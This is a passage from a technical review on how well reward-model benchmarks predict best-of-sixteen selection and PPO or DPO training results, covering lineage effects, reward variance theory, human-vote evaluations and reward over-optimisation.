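Developers care about benchmark accuracy mainly as a forecast of how well a reward model will work in practice. To test this, researchers fix a policy and a set of prompts, use each reward model to select the policy's answers or to train the policy, and measure the quality of the resulting answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a strict version of this design. Four training runs start from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and share their prompts, settings and generation budget, so only the reward model differs. Evaluators independent of the reward models then grade the four policies, since a grader closely related to one of the reward models might share its mistakes and give high marks to answers that contain them.

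Tests that use a reward model to select answers or train a policy measure the reward model and the policy together. The same backbone can therefore help in one test and hurt in another, as Malik and colleagues found when they ran both kinds of test.

### Selecting the best of sixteen answers

For the selection test, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. They graded the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. This experiment produced the 0.87 correlation with RewardBench 2 mentioned earlier. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality best predicted the results. The mathematics domain was especially good at predicting results on mathematics and code.

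The team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. With the three stronger policies they also tried, more of the 16 answers were correct, so choosing among the answers mattered less. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, a random pick is correct 94% of the time.

The correlation is also high partly because the 113 reward models range from very bad to very good. For 14 of them with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 72.9, it is 0.66. At that level, the benchmark is still useful for choosing a model, but less reliable.

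### Training a policy with PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy in short rounds. In each round, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A second network, the critic, estimates the score the policy can expect, and an answer's advantage is its actual score minus this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion in that direction, often 20%, further change in the same round doesn't improve the training objective. This limits how far a few lucky answers can move the policy.

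Over many rounds, the training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models had Tulu backbones and were trained on the Tulu preference data, some with the Skywork data added. These nine scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the nine tests. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data, averaged 60.3. The best policy came from a reward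 model that scored only 55.6 on RewardBench 2.

Three reward models trained on reversed labels did worse, scoring 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark, while the policies trained with them scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. So benchmark scores could be used to identify bad reward models for PPO, but not to rank the decent ones. According to Malik and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that reward models with different benchmark accuracy performed similarly well in PPO.

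One possible reason is that different rewards can change a policy in similar ways. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained 20 copies of a small Qwen3 model on different rule-based rewards, such as readability and vocabulary diversity. The changes in the copies' output probabilities varied along about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. This experiment did not test whether the same holds for learned reward models and an 8B policy.

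A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores of the 17 reward models on the benchmark (72.9) and in best-of-16 selection (56.4). But the policy trained with it scored only 54.5, barely above the starting point and below the policy trained with one of the reversed-label models.

The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 when the three trained on reversed labels are excluded. Malik and colleagues found that RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench, like RewardBench 2, predicted best-of-16 results well but PPO results poorly.

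### Lineage and training prompts

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to a mismatch between the reward model and the PPO setup. The reward model's backbone may have a different lineage from the policy, or its training prompts may differ from the PPO prompts, which came from the Tulu preference data. The table lists the seven reward models that the team trained with the same learning rate and one pass through the data.

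| Backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork (repeat) | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
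| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu (repeat) | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

On the combined data, replacing the Tulu backbone with Llama Instruct raises the benchmark score by 4.5 points and the best-of-16 score by about 2, but lowers the policy's score by about 5. On the Tulu data alone, the same change raises the first two scores by about 10 and 1.4 points and lowers the policy's score by 3.5. Llama Instruct is therefore the worse backbone for training this policy, even though it makes the more accurate reward model.

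These losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The two repeats differ from the original runs by 0.8 and 1.3 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between repeats. The gap also remained when the team ran PPO with a weaker KL penalty.

The evidence for an effect of training prompts is weaker. With the Tulu backbone, replacing the Tulu data with the Skywork data lowers the policy's score by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Another reward model, trained for two passes on the Skywork data, produced a policy that scored 57.0, so the loss is probably real. But changing the dataset changes the answers and labels as well as the prompts, and the Tulu data includes answers written by the starting policy. Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data did no harm, so the loss seems to come from leaving out the Tulu data.

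In this experiment, lineage refers to a model's post-training branch. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a pretrained model, so the mismatch must come from their separate post-training. Reward models built on the Tulu RL checkpoint produced policies that scored 59.8 and 59.9, so a reward model can start from a later checkpoint than the policy if both come from the same branch.

Backbones from other families might or might not fit even worse. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because PPO is complicated to implement when the tokenizers differ. Hamidieh and colleagues did use PPO with differing tokenizers, training a Qwen3 policy on the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B, but they were studying how to predict the result of such training, not the effect of lineage.

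The experiment also used only one starting policy, so it can't fully separate poor fit from a general weakness of Llama Instruct as a backbone for PPO. Let $U_{pb}$ be the score of policy $p$ after training with a reward model built on backbone $b$, where T stands for Tulu and L for Llama Instruct. The effect of fit is

$$(U_{TT}-U_{TL})-(U_{LT}-U_{LL}).$$

The experiment measures only the first difference, which is about 5 points on the combined data. If the second difference were also 5, reward models built on Llama Instruct would be worse for both policies, and lineage would not explain the gap. A negative second difference would mean that each policy does best with a reward model from its own branch. Measuring the second difference would take a few PPO runs that start from Llama Instruct.

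### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can order answers correctly and still give a policy very little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this for policy-gradient methods, the group to which PPO belongs. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer $y$ to a prompt, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. Ignoring the KL penalty, training changes $\theta_y$ in proportion to

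$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. An answer affects training only if the policy is reasonably likely to write it and its score differs from the average.

Because a probability is never greater than 1, $\pi(y)^2\le\pi(y)$, and so

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2=\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

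The left side is the squared length of the gradient, the vector of all these changes. If the policy's likely answers get almost the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Suppose the policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are 100% accurate, but the second gives a gradient 100 times smaller.

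Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the example above, so a fair comparison has to put the reward models on the same scale first. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model separates good answers from terrible ones the policy never writes, but gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy does write. The same reward model could work well for training another policy that writes the terrible answers. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This helps explain why benchmarks predict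 how well a reward model selects answers better than they predict how well it trains a policy.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the truth and trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the training answers came from the policy. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but reduced the gaps between its scores. The table shows three of the five trained models and both versions of ArmoRM.

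| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which included a reward model built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first few passes, a trained reward model could improve the policy faster than ArmoRM's scores did, but with longer training its gains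 levelled off sooner and could reverse.

All five trained models started from the policy's own checkpoint, so lineage can't explain the differences between them. Training on the policy's answers made a reward model better at separating those answers, which may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better policies when the preference data included answers from Tulu SFT.

Low variance in the reward scores might also explain the lineage effect, but nobody has shown this. The reward models built on Llama Instruct chose well among Tulu SFT's answers in the best-of-16 test, so poor ranking of the starting policy's answers probably isn't the cause, at least on those prompts. The reward models may have scored these answers too close together, or misjudged answers that the policy began to write only later in training. Measuring the variance would take little compute compared with a PPO run.

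In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. For every policy, the rewards assigned by the model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance and rose the most during training, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. The team chose the four models for their range of benchmark scores, so the experiment wasn't designed to test lineage.

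### A test judged by human votes

For PPE, Frick and colleagues used human votes to judge the trained policies. They took nine reward models that ranked high on RewardBench and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer in a preference pair. The rejected answer came from a random lower rank, which was the same for every reward model. In September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and three untrained models, without knowing which was which.

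| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 |

Each score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes against it. Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy.

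RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. The best predictor was accuracy on PPE's own collection of human votes, ahead of its tests of correctness. Overall, PPE's correlation with the results was 0.77, but with only nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Chatbot Arena supplied both the votes in the benchmark and the votes on the policies, so part of the agreement may reflect the tastes of its users. When the researchers adjusted the results for answer style, the human-vote measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures did as well as before.

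A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the results better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy can exploit any weakness during training.

Shared lineage was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result in this experiment. Skywork-Reward, built on Llama 3.1 8B like the policy, didn't improve the policy, while InternLM2 7B, from another family, raised the policy's score by 26 points. This doesn't contradict the PPO result, because the reward models here only ranked answers that the starting policy had already written. The size of the differences between their scores therefore didn't matter, and they never scored answers from later in training. In that respect the test is closer to best-of-16 selection than to PPO.

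### Larger reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy can raise its score without writing better answers. Optimising beyond some point makes the answers worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgements. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then stalled or declined. The curves varied regularly with reward-model size, but the effect of the amount of preference data was less clear.

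Aouad and colleagues' theory caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for a policy with KL divergence $K$, in addition to the $\sqrt{\log M}$ limit for $M$ comparisons described earlier. The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with $\log M$, and going further risks over-optimisation.

The standard formula for the divergence under best-of-N selection is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. It gives 1.8 for the 16 answers in the RewardBench 2 experiment and 8.0 for the 8,192 that Aouad and colleagues used. Best-of-16 is therefore a mild test that may not reach the point where a reward model's errors do much damage. The PPO scores from Malik and colleagues can also miss a decline, because the team reported the best checkpoint from each run.

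Later results conflict on the effect of reward-model size. In the human-vote experiment, the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy. The policy trained with InternLM2 20B scored 31 points lower than the one trained with InternLM2 7B, even though the 20B model was slightly more accurate on PPE's correctness tests. The scores for the two Athene models were too close to tell apart.

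*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that its method, POLAR, clearly benefits from size. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one was much better for training a policy with PPO. It also beat WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters, by 6.7% on average across 20 benchmarks. The comparison with WorldPM is less informative about size because POLAR, unlike conventional reward models, needs a reference answer for each prompt.

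Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using only Qwen3 models, so differences between model families couldn't affect the results. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on labels from a 32B gold model. The policies learned by online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better story in each pair. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even among judges already bigger than the 4B policy, though the gains were less regular for judges that reasoned before giving a verdict.

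These reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size, but training with the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the gold model's rating of the policy peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the finished, more accurate ones.

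The verdict-only judges may have done better partly because the gold model is also verdict-only and the team trained it with the same method. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The similarity to the gold model matters less when comparing small and large verdict-only judges, because both share it.
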